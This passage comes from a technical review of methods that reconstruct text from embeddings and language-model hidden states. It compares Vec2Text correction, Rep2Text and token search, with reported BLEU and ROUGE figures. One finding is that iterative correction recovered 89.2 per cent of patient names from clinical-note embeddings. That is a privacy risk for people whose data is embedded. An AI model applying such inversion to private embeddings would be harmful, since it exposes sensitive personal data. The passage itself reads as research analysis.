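Correction also reduces the inverter's tendency to make up plausible content. Morris and colleagues tested a Wikipedia-trained model on clinical notes containing patients' names. The inverter alone recovered 10.8 per cent of full names, and correction raised this to 89.2 per cent. Names are hard to guess from context, so the improvement must come largely from comparing each draft's vector with the target. The method still made mistakes that look like real names, such as "Arpson" for "Arntson".

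Long, unfamiliar texts remained difficult. BLEU was 95.5 for short Quora questions but only 14.5 for 128-token news passages, although the average cosine similarity was at least 0.95 on every dataset.

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) extends Vec2Text to newer commercial embedding services. Its method stops correcting a draft when the cosine similarity stops improving. This saves computation, but a draft can stop improving before it reaches the original, just as a token search can get stuck.

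Vec2Text's method of repeatedly correcting a draft doesn't transfer easily to the hidden states of a language model. When Zhao and colleagues adapted it to last-token states, 50 corrections didn't consistently improve the results. On Wikipedia passages, ROUGE-1 stayed at 0.38 for Mistral-7B and fell from 0.37 to 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B. They suggest that last-token states give the corrector less useful feedback. This is plausible, because embedding models learn to give similar texts similar vectors, so the distance to the target tends to shrink as a draft improves. A language model's last-token state is used to predict the next token, so a draft with more of the right words may not be any closer to the target.

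The test doesn't rule out a better-trained corrector. Morris and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on five million passages with GTR, while Zhao and colleagues trained for ten epochs on the Wikipedia data they used for Rep2Text. Zhao and colleagues report that their training had converged, but they give results only for plain correction, without the beam search that produced most of Vec2Text's exact recoveries.

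Another option is to start a token search such as GCG from an inverter's draft. The search would change individual tokens and keep the swaps that bring the state closer to the target. The results of these searches depend heavily on the starting text, and Rep2Text's drafts already contain about half the words of a 16-token original. The search would need the model's weights, and it could replace a plausible invented detail with an odd token that matches better. A fluency penalty would limit that, but it could also reject a correct, unusual word.

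Inverters are less useful when the goal is to maximize a single feature's activation. One could train an inverter on texts paired with the feature's activation, but it would have no examples above the highest activation in its training data. It could still supply varied, ordinary texts with moderate activations, which a search for the maximum skips.
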